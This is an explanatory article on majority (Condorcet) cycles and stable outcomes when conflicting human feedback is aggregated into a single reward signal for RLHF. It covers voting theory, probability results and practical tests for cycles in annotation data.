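# Majority cycles and stable outcomes when conflicting human feedback is combined into one training signal

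## The feedback to be combined and what a stable outcome means

A majority cycle, or Condorcet cycle, occurs when most people in a group prefer option A to option B, most prefer B to C, and most prefer C to A. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, described it in 1785. A cycle can occur even when each person's own ranking is consistent. The problem now also arises in artificial intelligence, because developers train large language models on the judgments of many people or on a written list of principles. People disagree and principles conflict, but developers have to combine them into one training signal. If the best available responses form a cycle, then whichever of them the model learns to give, a majority would prefer a different one.

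### From comparisons to a trained model

*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). An existing language model writes two responses to the same prompt, and a human annotator picks the one that better meets some criterion, such as helpfulness. Developers use many such choices to fit a reward model, typically a neural network, that gives each response a single number. They assume that the annotators' choices reflect one true reward plus noise, and they adjust the network to make the observed choices as likely as possible. They then use reinforcement learning to train the language model to write responses that score highly.

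The Bradley-Terry model supplies the link between scores and choices. If r(y) is the score of response y, then

P(y beats y′) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(y) − r(y′)))).

Each response's chance depends only on the difference between the two scores. Equal scores give each response a 50% chance, and a lead of about 0.62 gives the higher-scoring one a 65% chance.

In the reinforcement learning step, the developers maximise the average reward minus τ times the KL divergence, which measures how far the trained model's distribution of responses has moved from the original model's. A larger τ penalises movement more heavily. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, note that τ is small in practice. In the limit as τ goes to zero, the best strategy is to give the highest-scoring response every time, so it matters a great deal which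 response that is. Some developers train the language model directly on the comparisons, without an explicit reward model, but they still pool the comparisons and produce a single model.

Constitutional methods replace some of the annotators with a model. In *Constitutional AI* (Bai et al., 2022), the developers write a list of principles, called the constitution. A feedback model, usually a pretrained language model, receives a multiple-choice question containing a prompt, two responses and a principle. The probabilities it gives to the two options become the targets for the reward model. These can be fractional, such as 0.7 and 0.3, whereas an annotator only picks one response. Bai and colleagues used this procedure only for harmlessness and kept human labels for helpfulness. The rest of the pipeline is the same as in RLHF.

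### Why the step to one signal is a vote

The reward model learns from many people's comparisons and gives each response one score, which puts the responses in order. Any procedure that turns many people's preferences into one score, ranking or winner is an aggregation rule. Such rules are the subject of social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting and collective decisions. *Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) locates the rule in the loss function, the quantity that training minimises. On its account, the usual Bradley-Terry loss corresponds to the Borda count, which ranks each response by its average share of wins against all the others. A team that picks a loss has therefore picked a voting rule, even if nobody on the team thought of it that way. Conitzer and colleagues call the result a "rather intransparent or flawed form of preference aggregation".

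The vote is easy to overlook because the standard dataset records the prompt, the chosen response and the rejected one, but not who chose. Suppose 65% of the comparisons favour A over B. Perhaps 65% of people firmly want A and the other 35% firmly want B, or perhaps everyone leans slightly towards A but chooses inconsistently. The reward model receives the same data in both cases. Pooling is right if the disagreement is noise around a shared opinion, because the noise averages out, but if people really disagree, pooling favours some people's preferences over others'.

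That decision can depend heavily on the voting rule. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters and three options in which three well-known rules each return a different winner from the same ballots. The majority preferences in this example form a cycle.

One reasonable objection to comparing RLHF with voting is that the two work differently. Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, point out that an election has a fixed list of candidates and that voters typically rank all of them. In RLHF the possible responses are endless, each annotator sees a handful, and the resulting score must also apply to responses nobody has compared. They conclude that developers must both generalise from the comparisons to new responses and combine the preferences of the people who made them, and that RLHF research has dealt almost exclusively with generalisation. That focus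 is defensible only where annotators do not seriously disagree. The differences from voting make the problem of combining conflicting preferences harder to study in RLHF, but they do not remove it.

A constitution does not remove the problem of cycles either, since its principles can take the place of voters. A person who prefers whichever option is better on more criteria is in effect holding a majority vote among the criteria. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014), Kenneth May used this idea in 1954 to explain why one person's choices between pairs of options often form a cycle.

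### Three groups and three answers

Suppose a 60-year-old man with no symptoms asks a chatbot whether he should have a blood test for prostate cancer, a question on which doctors disagree. Response A recommends the test. Response B explains the benefits and harms and leaves the decision to him. Response C gives no advice and refers him to his doctor. The annotators fall into three groups. The members of each group rank the responses the same way, and each group's weight is its share of the population.

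| Group | Share | Ranking | A reason for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | A over B over C | Wants as much direct help as possible |
| 2 | 35% | B over C over A | Wants the facts, and distrusts a chatbot that recommends tests |
| 3 | 25% | C over A over B | Wants a doctor to decide; failing that, prefers clear advice to a list of statistics |

Each ranking is reasonable and consistent. Pairwise majority combines them by comparing two responses at a time and choosing the one that more than half of the people prefer. A beats B because groups 1 and 3, who make up 40% + 25% = 65% of the population, place A above B. B beats C because groups 1 and 2 (40% + 35% = 75%) place B above C. But C beats A, even though A beats B and B beats C, because groups 2 and 3 (35% + 25% = 60%) place C above A.

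The expectation fails because the 65% and the 75% are not all the same people. A consistent person who prefers A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C, but only group 1, a minority, holds both of those preferences.

A Condorcet winner is a response that beats every other response by pairwise majority. The example has none, because A loses to C, B loses to A, and C loses to B. These results form a Condorcet cycle, a chain of pairwise majorities that returns to its start. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause, 2025) uses the same three rankings with arbitrary group shares. Everyone outside group 2 prefers A to B, everyone outside group 3 prefers B to C, and everyone outside group 1 prefers C to A, so the cycle appears whenever each group holds less than half of the population.

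When no single response beats all the others, we can still find the Smith set, the smallest set of responses that each beat every response outside it. If we add a response D that invents a survival statistic, and all three groups rank it last, then A, B and C each beat D with 100%. The Smith set is A, B and C, because no smaller set qualifies. For example, A alone fails because C beats it, and A and B together fail for the same reason. The Smith set therefore excludes D but doesn't determine which of the other three responses to give.

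A reward model cannot reproduce these majorities, because it would have to score A above B, B above C and C above A, which is impossible. Liu and colleagues prove more generally that, setting ties aside, a reward model that agrees with every pairwise majority exists if and only if the majorities contain no Condorcet cycle.

### A cycle underneath a winner

A cycle in the data is not by itself a reason to worry about the outcome. Liu and colleagues construct an example with four responses. Each percentage is the share of people who prefer the response in the row to the response in the column.

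| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 | Response 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response 1 | – | 51% | 46% | 47% |
| Response 2 | 49% | – | 51% | 48% |
| Response 3 | 54% | 49% | – | 49% |
| Response 4 | 53% | 52% | 51% | – |

Response 1 beats response 2, response 2 beats response 3, and response 3 beats response 1, which forms a cycle. But response 4 beats all three, so it is the Condorcet winner and the only member of the Smith set. If a model always gives response 4, no majority prefers a different answer, regardless of how the other three compare with each other.

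No reward model can match all six majorities in the table, because of the cycle. A reward model can still give response 4 the highest score, and it then misorders only responses that the language model should not be giving anyway. The cycle is harmless to the extent that training concentrates on the top response. With a noticeable penalty τ, the language model still gives the lower responses some of the time, and their scores affect how often it gives each. Even so, a developer who finds a cycle should first check whether it lies inside the Smith set or below it.

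### What Arrow's theorem rules out

Kenneth Arrow showed in 1951 that majority voting is not the only procedure with this kind of problem. He set five conditions for turning individual rankings into a collective one, given here in the modern form used by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The procedure must accept every possible combination of individual rankings (unrestricted domain). It must return a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle (social ordering). If everyone prefers one option to another, the collective ranking must agree (weak Pareto). No person's preferences may always prevail (non-dictatorship). The collective order of two options may depend only on how people order those two (independence of irrelevant alternatives). With more than two options, no procedure meets all five. Pairwise majority satisfies weak Pareto, independence and, in general, non-dictatorship,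 but it returns a cycle on the medical example. The theorem means that at least one condition has to be given up, and there is room to choose which. It does not show that cycles are common, that all rules are equally bad or that collective choice is arbitrary. The Borda count gives up independence. Unrestricted domain can be dropped where opinions lie along a single scale. If group 3 had ranked C over B over A, every group would like responses less the further they lay from its favourite on the scale from most to least directive, and B would beat A by 60% to 40% and C by 75% to 25%. The theorem also concerns only rankings, so it does not cover procedures that use grades on a common scale or comparable strengths of preference. RLHF has no fixed list of options, so the survey *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) treats results of this kind as suggestive for RLHF but not decisive.

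### Four meanings of "stable"

People who discuss feedback aggregation use "stable" for at least four different properties, and a method can have one without the others.

An outcome is majority-stable if no rival is preferred by a majority. In the medical example, none of A, B and C is majority-stable, because 60% prefer C to A, 65% prefer A to B, and 75% prefer B to C. If there are no ties, a single response is majority-stable exactly when it is the Condorcet winner, as response 4 in the table is. Some training methods instead look for a probability mix of responses that no other mix beats on average.

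A rule is well-defined if it returns an outcome for every possible set of preferences, whether or not that outcome is stable. The rule "choose the Condorcet winner" is not well-defined, because the medical example has no Condorcet winner. The rule "do what group 1 wants" is well-defined and returns A, even though 60% of the population objects. RLHF is closer to the second rule. Once the developers have a reward model, the training objective with a positive τ has exactly one solution, as Pásztor and colleagues note, whether or not the comparisons behind the reward were cyclic. Training therefore proceeds as usual, with no error message to reveal a cycle.

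An outcome is robust if it would be the same had the developers collected slightly different comparisons. Response 4 is majority-stable but hardly robust, since it beats response 3 by only 51% to 49%. If two people in a hundred change their minds about that pair, response 3 beats response 4, no Condorcet winner remains, and the Smith set grows from one response to all four. In the medical example, the cycle is robust, because more than a tenth of the population would have to switch from C to A to reverse the closest of the three majorities. The fitted reward in that example is fragile. Pásztor and colleagues observe that if the dataset contains comparisons of A with B and of B with C, but none of A with C, the fit places A on top. By the same reasoning, a dataset without the A–B pair places B on top, and one without the B–C pair places C on top. The result changes with the choice of pairs,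 even though the annotators hold the same opinions in all three cases.

The last property is convergence, which means that the training process settles on the outcome instead of continuing to move. In the medical example, a simple procedure would start from some response and repeatedly replace it with one that a majority prefers. Starting from A, it would move to C, then B, then back to A, and repeat this cycle forever. Practical methods are more sophisticated but can have a related problem. In Nash learning from human feedback, two models play against each other, and each learns to write responses that people prefer to the other's. An equilibrium of this game always exists, even when the preferences are cyclic. But Pásztor and colleagues warn that each model is optimising against a moving opponent, which can hinder convergence, so a given training run may not reach the equilibrium.

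## How many groups and responses it takes for a cycle to appear

Anyone planning to collect feedback can judge the risk of a cycle beforehand. The risk rises with the number of responses compared, but it depends even more on how people's opinions differ. Some common patterns of disagreement rule out cycles.

### The exact condition for three responses

Three responses allow six strict rankings. The three in the medical example are rotations of one another, since moving the top response to the bottom turns each ranking into the next. The other three rankings are also rotations of one another, but they run in the opposite direction. Each ranking has a share of the population:

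| Rankings in the medical example | Share | Opposite rankings | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B over C | a₁ | B over A over C | b₁ |
| B over C over A | a₂ | C over B over A | b₂ |
| C over A over B | a₃ | A over C over B | b₃ |

Liu and colleagues show that the majorities form the cycle A over B, B over C, C over A exactly when all three of these conditions hold:

- A beats B: a₁ + a₃ + b₃ > 1/2
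- B beats C: a₁ + a₂ + b₁ > 1/2
- C beats A: a₂ + a₃ + b₂ > 1/2

If all three sums fall below one half, the cycle runs the other way. In every other case without ties, the majorities give a consistent order.

In the medical example nobody holds the opposite rankings, so the b-shares are zero and the conditions require only that each group be smaller than half of the total.

Most real populations also include people with the opposite rankings, who work against the cycle. The three sums total 1 + a₁ + a₂ + a₃, because a person with one of the a-rankings counts in two of them and a person with one of the b-rankings counts in one. In a cycle, each sum is more than 1/2, so the total is more than 3/2 and more than half of the population must hold the a-rankings. Strong disagreement therefore produces a cycle only if most people's rankings are rotations of one another.

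The three majorities in a three-way cycle cannot add up to more than 2, so at least one is two-thirds or smaller. MacIver (2017), in *How likely are Condorcet cycles in supermajorities?*, notes that requiring more than two-thirds rules out three-way cycles, but that the threshold rises to 1 − 1/N for N options. Four responses can form a cycle with 75% behind every link. With ordinary majorities and no ties, though, any longer cycle includes three responses that form a cycle themselves. Liu and colleagues prove this by using the majority between two responses that are not neighbours in the cycle, which closes a shorter cycle whichever way it goes. So if more than two-thirds of people agree on every pair of responses, there is no cycle of any length.

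### The classical probabilities

The oldest way to estimate the risk of a cycle is to assume that each person picks one of the six rankings at random with equal chances, which social choice theorists call the impartial culture. Three people can then hold 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 combinations of rankings. A cycle appears when they hold three different rankings from the same column of the table above, which happens in 12 of the combinations, or 5.6%. The chance rises to 8.7% with 101 people and levels off at about 8.8% for larger groups.

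If the three majority votes were independent coin flips, the chance of a cycle would be 25%, because two of the eight possible sets of results are cycles. It is much lower because someone who prefers A to B and B to C cannot prefer C to A, so people who support two links of the cycle oppose the third. As the population grows, the chance approaches 1/4 − (3/2π) arcsin(1/3), or about 8.8%.

Another approach treats every possible division of the population into six shares as equally likely. Liu and colleagues sampled such divisions by computer and found that about 6% produce a cycle (the exact figure is 1/16).

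The two numbers apply to different kinds of populations. Under the impartial culture, a large population splits almost evenly across the six rankings, so each pairwise vote ends near 50–50 and the cycles consist of tiny majorities. The uniform draw includes lopsided populations, many with one dominant view. Neither number is very informative about a particular prompt, because both are calculated as if the developer knew nothing about what people think.

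### More responses

Adding responses raises the risk quickly under the impartial culture. Simulations with 25 people give these chances that no response is a Condorcet winner:

| Responses | 3 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No Condorcet winner | 8.4% | 16.6% | 24.2% | 35.7% | 47.5% |

*Condorcet Winner Probabilities* proves that when there are very many voters and all rankings are equally likely, the chance of a Condorcet winner falls with each added candidate and tends to zero.

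Liu and colleagues study the case closer to RLHF, with a fixed number m of annotators and a growing number n of responses. They assume that every annotator ranks all n responses. With at least three annotators, three responses and equally likely rankings, they prove that

P(at least one Condorcet cycle) ≥ 1 − c₁ exp(−c₂ n),

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants.

The proof divides the responses into triples that share no members. How the annotators order one triple has no bearing on how they order another, so whether each triple contains a cycle is independent of the others. With three annotators, each triple has a 1/18 chance of a cycle, so the probability that none has one is 17/18 raised to the number of triples. With 30 responses there are ten triples, and the probability of a cycle is at least about 44%. With 100 responses it is at least about 85%. The true probabilities are higher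 because cycles can also form among responses from different triples.

Four annotators need a separate argument because they can't produce a three-way cycle. Each of the cycle's three majorities would need at least three votes, or nine in total, but four people with consistent preferences can supply only eight. Liu and colleagues therefore use sets of four responses, each of which has at least a 1 in 2,304 chance of containing a cycle. The theorem still holds, but with 100 responses the proof guarantees only about a 1% chance of a cycle.

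A cycle somewhere among 100 responses may lie below a Condorcet winner and do no harm. The more important result therefore concerns the winner itself. Liu and colleagues show that, up to logarithmic factors, the probability that a Condorcet winner exists shrinks in proportion to

n^(1 − m/⌈m/2⌉),

where ⌈m/2⌉ is half the number of annotators, rounded up.

A rough argument for three annotators shows where the exponent comes from. For a given response, list the responses that each annotator ranks above it. The response is a Condorcet winner only if no rival appears on two of the lists. Two random lists of length k share about k²/n members, so the lists can be no longer than roughly √n. Each annotator's list is that short with probability about 1/√n, and all three are with probability about n^(−3/2). Any of the n responses could be the winner, so the probability that a winner exists is about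 n times this, or n^(−1/2).

| Annotators | Chance of a Condorcet winner shrinks like | Reduction when responses increase 100-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | n^(−1/2) | 10 times |
| 5 | n^(−2/3) | about 22 times |
| 7 | n^(−3/4) | about 32 times |
| Any even number from 4 | n^(−1) | 100 times |

The probability of a Condorcet winner declines fastest with an even number of annotators, because a winner must then avoid ties as well as defeats. Liu and colleagues credit the exact rate for odd numbers of annotators and equally likely rankings to Sauermann's *On the probability of a Condorcet winner among a large number of alternatives* (2022), and they extend that result to a model in which some responses are better than others.

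### The Luce model

In the Luce model, each response has a positive weight. An annotator ranks the responses by drawing them at random one at a time, from first place to last, and each remaining response's chance of being drawn is proportional to its weight. If A, B and C have weights 4, 2 and 1, A comes first with probability 4/7. If B comes first instead, A comes second with probability 4/5. When all the weights are equal, the model reduces to the impartial culture.

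Liu and colleagues prove that both of their results also hold under this model if all weights stay between two fixed positive limits. Cycles still become almost certain as n grows, and the chance of a Condorcet winner still shrinks at the rate in the table. The second result holds even if some annotators have arbitrary preferences, as long as more than half follow the model.

The constants in the first result now depend on the number of annotators and on how far apart the weights are. If no weight is more than twice another, the proof's lower bound on the chance of a cycle reaches 50% only at about 29,000 responses with three annotators and more than 16 million with five. The true chance must be considerably higher, but a developer can't use the theorem to find it for a few dozen responses.

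### More annotators

In these theorems, the probability of a cycle approaches one as the number of responses grows. Under the Luce model with unequal weights, it approaches zero as more people give feedback on the same responses.

In the Luce model, an annotator prefers response i to response j with probability λᵢ/(λᵢ + λⱼ), where λᵢ is the weight of response i. This is the Bradley-Terry model, with the logarithm of the weight as the score. A and B in the example above have weights 4 and 2, so two-thirds of a large population prefers A to B. Two-thirds also prefers B to C, and four-fifths prefers A to C. The population has no cycle, and a reward model can represent its preferences perfectly. A small panel can still produce a cycle because its majorities may differ from the population's. With three annotators, the probability of a cycle is about 2.5%, and it goes to zero as more annotators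 judge the same three responses.

The medical example behaves in the opposite way, because the population itself has a cycle and a larger panel is more likely to reveal it. Three annotators chosen at random form a cycle only if they come from three different groups, which happens with probability 6 × 0.40 × 0.35 × 0.25 = 21%. Otherwise, at least two of them share a ranking and outvote the third. The probability of a cycle rises to about 78% with 25 annotators and about 98% with 101.

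*An Implication of the k-option Condorcet jury mechanism* (2001) shows that, with three options, the probability of a cycle approaches either zero or one as the number of people increases if their rankings depart systematically from equal chances, even slightly. Zero is more typical. The 8.8% figure holds in a large population only if the chances are balanced.

Whether the population has a cycle is a separate question from whether the panel has one, and the theorems of Liu and colleagues concern the panel. In *On the (Sample) Condorcet Efficiency of Majority Rule*, Regenwetter, Adams and Grofman criticise the usual research for comparing two results from the same sample. They ask instead how likely a voting procedure is to match the majority preferences of the whole population. This question matters to developers too, because annotators usually stand in for a much larger number of users.

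### Patterns of opinion that prevent cycles

The simplest protection against a cycle is for more than half of the people to share a ranking. If 51% do, they win every pairwise vote, so the majority result matches their ranking. The absence of a cycle doesn't show that the outcome is fair, because the other 49% may rank the winner last.

Duncan Black showed in 1948 that single-peaked preferences also prevent cycles. Preferences are single-peaked if the options can be put in one line so that each person has a favourite and likes other options less the further they lie from it on either side. If the people are lined up by their favourites, the middle person's favourite beats any option to its left, because the middle person and everyone to that person's right prefer it, and they make up more than half the group. The same argument works for options to its right.

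In the medical example, group 3's preferences are not single-peaked on the line from most to least directive, because it ranks the middle response, B, last. Rearranging the line does not help, because single-peaked preferences over three responses require that no group ranks the middle one last, and each response is ranked last by one of the groups.

Amartya Sen generalised this in 1966 with a condition called value restriction. In every set of three options, there must be one that nobody ranks last, one that nobody ranks first, or one that nobody ranks in the middle. Majorities are then consistent if the number of voters is odd. The third case covers polarising responses. If everyone ranks a blunt refusal either first or last, the same people prefer it to each alternative, so it beats both or loses to both and cannot be part of a three-way cycle. The medical example violates the condition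 because each response is ranked first by one group, second by another and last by another.

Single-peaked rankings usually prevent a cycle even when there are a few exceptions. *Partial single-peakedness* (Feld and Grofman, 1986) reports a simulation by Niemi in which a larger share of single-peaked rankings made a consistent majority order more likely, but did not guarantee one. For example, if 14 of group 3's 25 percentage points change their ranking to C over B over A, which is single-peaked on the line, 89% of the population is single-peaked. But A still beats B by 51% to 49%, so the cycle remains. It disappears once more than 15 points have changed.

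The remaining protection against cycles is that annotators share one ordering of the responses and depart from it only through noise, as in the Luce model with a large panel. This is the most plausible protection when responses differ mainly in quality. If one answer invents a statistic and another has the facts right, annotators may make mistakes, but they don't split into groups with opposing rankings.

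### Disagreement along several dimensions

Preferences are single-peaked only if the responses can be arranged along one line that works for everybody. Responses to the medical question differ in both how directive they are and how much statistical detail they give, and someone who wants clear advice may want a lot of detail or none. If people's preferences on the two features are independent, no single line can represent them.

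We can place every possible response on a plane, with one feature on each axis, and assume that each person prefers responses closer to their favourite point. In 1976 the political scientist Richard McKelvey proved that, unless the favourite points are arranged in an unusually symmetrical way, majority rule has no Condorcet winner, and a sequence of majority votes can lead from any point to any other.

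Three groups are enough to see why there is no winner. Suppose their favourite points form a triangle and, as in the medical example, any two groups are a majority. If a response is not on the side joining the favourites of groups 1 and 2, moving it to the nearest point on that side brings it closer to both favourites. Both groups prefer the new response, so it wins with 75%. The same argument applies to the other two sides. No point is on all three sides, so every response loses to another. If the favourites are on a line instead, the middle group's favourite is on the segment joining each pair of favourites, so no majority wants to move away from it.

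Any procedure that keeps replacing the current response with one that a majority prefers could follow a sequence of votes like this one. Each step has majority support, but the sequence can end at a response far outside the triangle, which all three groups like less than the one they started from.

McKelvey's theorem assumes that every point on the plane is available. A handful of responses chosen from the plane is much more likely to have a winner. In one set of simulations of three-candidate elections in which voters prefer nearby candidates, the chance of a cycle fell from 5% with 100 voters to 0.5% with 1,000 and 0.06% with 10,000. Cycles became rare because many voters were spread smoothly over the space, and three tight clusters of opinion would not give the same protection.

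### How well random rankings describe feedback

Social choice theorists have long objected that the impartial culture exaggerates disagreement, as Tsetlin, Regenwetter and Grofman do in *The impartial culture maximizes the probability of majority cycles*. The objection cannot apply to populations that already contain a cycle, since a large sample from the medical example's population has a cycle almost every time. For populations without one, it implies that 8.8% is a worst case. The rate in real elections is far lower, with cycles in 0.7% of the 883 three-candidate contests in one analysis. These results don't establish the rate for annotators' comparisons, which depends on the feedback data.

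Liu and colleagues agree that equal chances are often unrealistic, but reply that the Luce model is not uniform. They also call it surprising that a Condorcet winner becomes unlikely even when one option has a relatively large weight. Their reply is correct, but the limits on the weights make it weaker than it seems. In their simulations, the favoured response has at most 1.65 times the weight of each of the others. Even at that maximum, an annotator prefers it to any given rival with a probability of only 62%, and ranks about 113 of 299 rivals above it on average. It is therefore not surprising that such a favourite rarely beats every rival. The assumption behind the theorem would fail if the best response were far better than nearly all the others and stayed so as the number of responses grew.

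The Luce model also gives every annotator the same weights, so annotators differ only by chance. It therefore cannot represent groups with firmly different values, which are the main reason to worry about cycles. Liu and colleagues leave open whether their rates hold for other distributions of preferences and what happens when the numbers of annotators and responses both grow.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that annotators typically rank only a few responses, whereas their theorems describe many. Developers often collect comparisons of between two and four responses per prompt. Two responses cannot form a cycle, and with four responses and 25 people, the chance that there is no Condorcet winner is only 16.6% even under the impartial culture. But a language model can write far more responses than annotators ever see, and reinforcement learning searches among them for the ones with the highest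 scores. The theorems are therefore a better guide to the responses a trained model might produce than to the few that annotators compared.

For a developer planning a dataset with a few responses per prompt, the pattern of disagreement usually matters more than the number of responses. It is therefore worth assigning more annotators to questions on which people hold distinct and principled positions, such as the medical one, and recording each annotator's group.

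## Testing feedback data for majority cycles

Developers who want to know whether their feedback contains a cycle must ask many people about the same three or more responses. They must then work out whether any cycle they find exists in the whole population or only among the annotators they asked.

### Collecting the comparisons

Data with two responses per prompt can never show a cycle, because they contain only one majority per prompt. Adding prompts does not help, because nobody has compared the new responses with the old ones. If annotators had seen only A and B for the medical question, developers would see A beat B by 65% to 35% but could not discover that C beats A.

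Annotators also have to compare every pair (3 pairs for three responses, 6 for four and 10 for five), and the responses have to differ in ways that people disagree about. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) tested four training methods on PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 annotators judged answers from 21 language models. The methods did poorly at learning people's values, which the paper attributes to the similarity of the answers. Three versions of one cautious reply would not produce a cycle even in a population whose preferences over A, B and C form one.

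Testing for majority cycles requires many annotators to judge each pair. In PRISM and in Anthropic's HH dataset, only one annotator judged each prompt, so there are no majorities to examine. *Cultivating Pluralism* introduces Community Alignment, a dataset with at least ten annotators for each of 2,582 prompts.

Ideally, each annotator judges all the pairs. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a survey of preference learning, cites a proof that comparisons of two responses cannot reveal hidden types of annotator, and that this takes rankings of three or more. In the medical example, the three majorities could also come from identical people who have no firm ranking and choose at random with those probabilities. If they judged all three pairs, about a third of such people would contradict themselves by choosing in a circle, but nobody in the three groups would. Asking for the three pairs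 separately is safer than asking for a ranking, because a ranking forces each annotator to be consistent.

### Letting annotators accept both responses

Someone who finds both responses acceptable can't answer the usual question, "Which response is better?" In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) instead asked 20 Malaysian participants to mark each response as acceptable or not. There were 107 prompts about local controversies, each with three responses that three participants judged. On 85 prompts (79%), at least two responses were each acceptable to two or more of the three participants. In 225 of the 321 cases, the participant accepted more than one response.

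The 79% is weaker evidence of consensus than it looks. Participants accepted 625 of the 963 responses (65%). If they had accepted responses at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more responses with majority approval. The study does show that people often accept several answers to a contested question, which matters for the design of a test.

Chua and colleagues argue that a forced choice always yields a winner, whether or not anyone rejects the loser. A forced choice can also create a false cycle. Suppose that half of the annotators find A and C equally acceptable, and the other half are evenly divided between them. If the indifferent half has to choose, and 70% of it picks C because C is shorter, then C wins by 60% to 40%. With a "both are fine" option, A and C would tie at 25% each, and the cycle in the medical example would lose its third link. Chua and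 colleagues did not run a forced-choice version for comparison, so the size of this effect is unknown. Annotators can also accept two responses and still prefer one of them. A developer can ask both which responses they accept and which they prefer, and treat a majority as conflict only where the minority also rejects the winner.

### Finding a cycle in the matrix

The next step is to put the shares in a matrix, with rows and columns as in the earlier table of four responses.

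| | A | B | C | Wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 65% | 40% | 1 |
| B | 35% | – | 75% | 1 |
| C | 60% | 25% | – | 1 |

Three responses form a cycle exactly when each of them wins once. With more responses, a developer only has to check every set of three, because without ties any longer cycle contains a three-response cycle. The win counts give the number of such cycles directly. With k responses, of which response i wins wᵢ comparisons, there are

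k(k−1)(k−2)/6 − Σ wᵢ(wᵢ−1)/2

of them. In the table of four responses, the win counts are 1, 1, 1 and 3, so the formula gives 4 − 3 = 1, which is the harmless cycle below response 4.

If the annotators do not match the population, the developer should calculate the shares within each group and weight them by the group's share of the population. A separate matrix for each group also helps identify the source of a cycle. If every group has a consistent order but the combined matrix has a cycle, the cycle comes from conflict between the groups.

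Developers should run the test on the original labels, because some data pipelines remove cycles before training. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a pipeline that corrects or gives less weight to comparisons that form cycles contradicting a trusted reward model. The paper lists conflicting annotator groups among the common sources of cycles, so the pipeline may remove genuine conflicts along with mistakes.

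### How many annotators a cycle takes

To confirm that a cycle is not a product of a small sample, the developer has to show that each of its majorities exists in the population. The weakest one needs the most annotators. For a majority of size p, a one-sided test at the 5% level has an 80% chance of detecting it with about

n = [(1.645 × 0.5 + 0.842 × √(p(1−p))) / (p − 0.5)]²

annotators. The number 1.645 sets the 5% risk of a false alarm and 0.842 sets the 80% chance of detection.

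| Majority in the population | Annotators needed |
|---|---|
| 75% (B over C) | 23 |
| 65% (A over B) | 67 |
| 60% (C over A) | 153 |
| 55% | 616 |
| 51% | about 15,500 |

The medical example therefore needs about 150 annotators per pair. The same 150 people can judge all three pairs. Their judgments would almost certainly confirm the two larger majorities, so the chance of confirming the whole cycle is about 79%. Running three tests requires no correction, because if the population has no cycle, at least one of the three majorities doesn't exist, and the test for that one passes at most 5% of the time. A developer who tests hundreds of prompts needs a correction, because up to 5% of the prompts without a cycle could pass.

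A small panel also cannot confirm a cycle, whatever its members choose. In a three-way cycle, the smallest of the three majorities is at most two-thirds of the panel, and two-thirds is a statistically significant majority only if the panel is large enough. The smallest panel that can pass all three tests has 30 people, with 20 supporting each link. Those 2,582 prompts in Community Alignment have at least ten annotators each, but ten are too few to confirm a cycle on any single prompt.

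These figures assume that annotators report their preferences without error. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examined cases in PRISM where one annotator had judged similar prompts, and found inconsistent preferences in 136 of 683 candidate pairs (19.9%). If annotators made the wrong choice 10% of the time, two judgments of the same question would disagree 18% of the time, close to the rate in PRISM. The majority for C over A would then shrink from 60% to 58%, and the test would need about 240 annotators. The true error rate may be lower, because the prompts in PRISM were similar rather than identical. Random errors shrink every majority but don't reverse any, so in a large sample they are more likely to hide a real cycle than to create one.

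Recording group membership makes up for much of this loss. Most of the sampling error in the medical example arises because a panel may, by chance, contain too many members of group 1. If the developer knows each group's share and recruits in proportion, only the errors within groups remain, and about 90 annotators are enough instead of 240. In practice the gain will be smaller, because labels such as age or country rarely match people's rankings that closely.

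### Comparing cycle rates with a null rate

Few projects can afford 150 annotators per prompt. A project can instead have a small panel judge many prompts, count how often cycles appear, and compare the result with a null rate, the rate expected if there were no real cycles or no real preferences.

One possible null rate is the 6.9% of cases in which five annotators produce a cycle by ranking three responses at random. Five people drawn from the medical example's population produce a cycle 34% of the time, because a cycle appears whenever no group supplies at least three of the five. A rate that far above the null suggests that the annotators come from groups whose rankings are rotations of one another.

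Random rankings are a poor model of annotators who share an opinion but sometimes make mistakes, because small panels of such annotators produce cycles at a lower rate. To test whether mistakes alone explain the observed cycles, the developer can fit a Bradley-Terry model to the data, simulate new annotators from the fitted scores, and count the cycles in the simulated data, all of which come from noise. If the real data contain clearly more cycles, that is evidence that a single score does not describe the population.

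Panels should have an odd number of members. With ten annotators and an evenly divided population, a pair ends in a tie about 25% of the time, and the number of cycles depends on how the developer treats ties.

### Splitting the matrix into scores and a cyclic remainder

Counting cycles ignores the size of the majorities. The HodgeRank method uses the sizes by splitting the matrix of pairwise comparisons into a part that scores can fit and a cyclic remainder.

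In the medical example, A leads B by 30 points (65% to 35%), B leads C by 50 and C leads A by 20. If the leads were differences between scores, they would add up to zero around the circle, because (A − B) + (B − C) + (C − A) = 0. They add up to 100. HodgeRank finds the scores that leave the smallest squared error. With three responses and equal numbers of comparisons, that means spreading the 100 points equally, so that the cyclic part is 33.3 points on each link. Subtracting it from the leads gives the part that scores can fit:

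| Link | Lead | Cyclic part | Part that scores can fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 30 | 33.3 | −3.3 |
| B over C | 50 | 33.3 | 16.7 |
| C over A | 20 | 33.3 | −13.3 |

The last column sums to zero, and scores of 3.3 for A, 6.7 for B and −10 for C reproduce it exactly. The squares of the leads total 3,800, and the cyclic part accounts for 3,333 of that, or 88%. The cyclic share is 86% if we use log-odds, as the Bradley-Terry model does, instead of points.

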